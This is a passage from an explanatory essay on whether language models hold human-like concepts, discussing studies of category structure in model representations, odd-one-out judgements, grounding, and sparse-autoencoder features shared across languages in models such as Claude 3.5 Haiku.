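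The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the failure rates shouldn't be read as describing models in late 2026. The logical point doesn't depend on the date. The 2018 survey treats putting the essence of a category into words as the last step towards a concept, but these models took that step and still got simpler things wrong. Machery's definition handles the case better because it requires the same body of information to serve most of the higher abilities, and whatever produced the models' definitions evidently wasn't reliably available when they had to classify or write.

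### Category boundaries and good examples

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and researchers can also look for categories in these numbers without asking the model anything. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, did this with more than 40 models and 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from classic 1970s studies of typicality. A standard program sorted the items into groups by their numbers, and the researchers compared these groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models reached about .55 at their best layer.

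Model size made little difference. BERT, a small model from 2018, scored .60. Older programs that only track which words occur near each other did about as well as recent models, so the boundary between fruit and furniture is apparently easy to learn from text.

The models matched people less well on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close the numbers a model uses to represent "robin" were to those for "bird", and compared the results with people's ratings of how typical each example was. The correlation was below .2 for most models, though BERT reached .38. The researchers conclude that language models capture the boundaries of categories but miss much of their internal structure.

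They also argue that models compress information more efficiently than people do, because the models' groups scored better than human categories on a measure that combines simplicity with closeness within each group. But the program that formed the groups makes the items in each group as close as possible in the numbers the model uses to represent them. Human categories weren't made to fit those numbers, so they were bound to score worse.

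The typicality result may also depend on the method. Barsalou's students could agree on a good example of fruit without a stored idea of fruit, and a model might likewise give sensible ratings of how typical robins and penguins are as birds, even if its internal numbers for "robin" and "bird" aren't especially close. Shani and colleagues could test only open models, because companies don't publish the internal numbers of models like GPT-5 and Claude.

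In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) relied on models' answers instead. They gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of three objects, showed Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 pictures of three objects, and asked each model which was the odd one out. They collected about 4.7 million answers from each model, covering 1,854 objects, and compared them with people's answers to the same questions.

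The third object serves as a context. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which describes the task as used with people, gives the example of a tomato and milk. They go together next to a table, because both are food, but perhaps not next to wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. The method can explain this without letting the representation of milk change at all. It gives every object a fixed score on each of several dimensions, and then takes the two objects whose scores overlap most as the pair. With made-up scores:

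| Object | Food | Drink | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The overlap of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores on each dimension. Tomato and milk have an overlap of 1, and neither overlaps with the table, so the table is the odd one out. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have an overlap of 1.5, so the tomato is the odd one out. The choice depends on which objects are compared, even though each object's scores stay the same.

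Du and colleagues found that 66 dimensions were enough to predict most of what could be predicted in each model's answers. Many resembled the 66 dimensions that earlier researchers had found in people's answers, such as "food-related" and "animal-related". Of GPT-3.5's dimensions, 31 correlated strongly with a human one, compared with 42 for Gemini, which had been given pictures. People relied more on appearance than the models did. For example, people had dimensions for red, white and black, while GPT-3.5 separated frozen treats from hot drinks.

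GPT-3.5's lack of a dimension for red fits another result. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' representations of about 4,442 words. Models without sensory experience matched people on features that have little to do with perception or action, but not on those that do. The survey's criterion of prediction across the senses is therefore likely to be harder to meet for a model trained only on text about apples than for one also trained on pictures of them.

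Du and colleagues also compared the two methods. For Qwen2-VL, a model that handles pictures, similarities based on its answers correlated .70 with people's, but those based on its internal numbers correlated only .42. For the text-only Llama 3.1, the figures were .51 and .49. So using internal numbers can greatly understate how closely a model matches people, though it doesn't for every model. The study's two main models date from 2023, and the smaller comparison with GPT-4 still found clear differences from people.

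### One feature for several languages

Changing the language is a useful test of context-independence, because "small", "petit" and "小" look nothing alike. Researchers can look inside a model for something all three share.

The usual tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the activity at one point in the network into simpler parts called features:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \sum_f a_f\,\mathbf{d}_f$$

Here **h** is the activity, a list of numbers. Each feature *f* has a fixed pattern $\mathbf{d}_f$ and a strength $a_f$, which is zero for most features at any moment. The prompt determines the strengths, while training determines the patterns and the weights that process the prompt. The sum of the patterns, each multiplied by its strength, never matches the activity exactly. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that an analysis of features misses whatever the sum leaves out, which limits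 what the analysis can establish.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied a related method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in several languages. According to Anthropic, the same features for smallness and for opposites became active each time and triggered a feature for largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question. Haiku shared more of its features between languages than a smaller model did.

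*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also describes experiments that replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, the feature for "small" with one for "hot", or one language with another. The model's answer changed accordingly. The synonym feature had to be added at about the same strength in every language. These experiments are stronger evidence than recordings of concept cells because they show that the features help produce the answer, while the recordings mostly show what makes a cell respond.

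Other studies broadly agree that models have some features shared across languages and others specific to one language. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages. The models used highly similar features for all the languages and separate ones to turn the result into a particular language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found features that are active mainly in one language, mostly in the middle and late layers. Turning on a language's features can make the model switch to that language.

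A feature that several languages share does not necessarily stand for a concept, however. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the features that were most consistently active across six languages just before a model gave its answer. These features responded to things like the colon before the answer, the verb that introduces it ("is" in English, "ist" in German) and the start of a new step in the reasoning. Features for word meanings might well be more common elsewhere in the text.

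The label on a feature is also the researchers' interpretation. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against saying too quickly that a feature "means" something, and proposes inferring the meaning from the feature's causes and effects. By that standard, the label on the "small" feature in Haiku is well supported, because replacing the feature with "hot" changes the answer as expected.

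A small elephant is thousands of times heavier than a large mouse, and people adjust for this without noticing. But the experiment varied only the language and kept the question the same, so the swaps don't show whether the same feature is active for both animals' sizes, or where in the model the adjustment happens.
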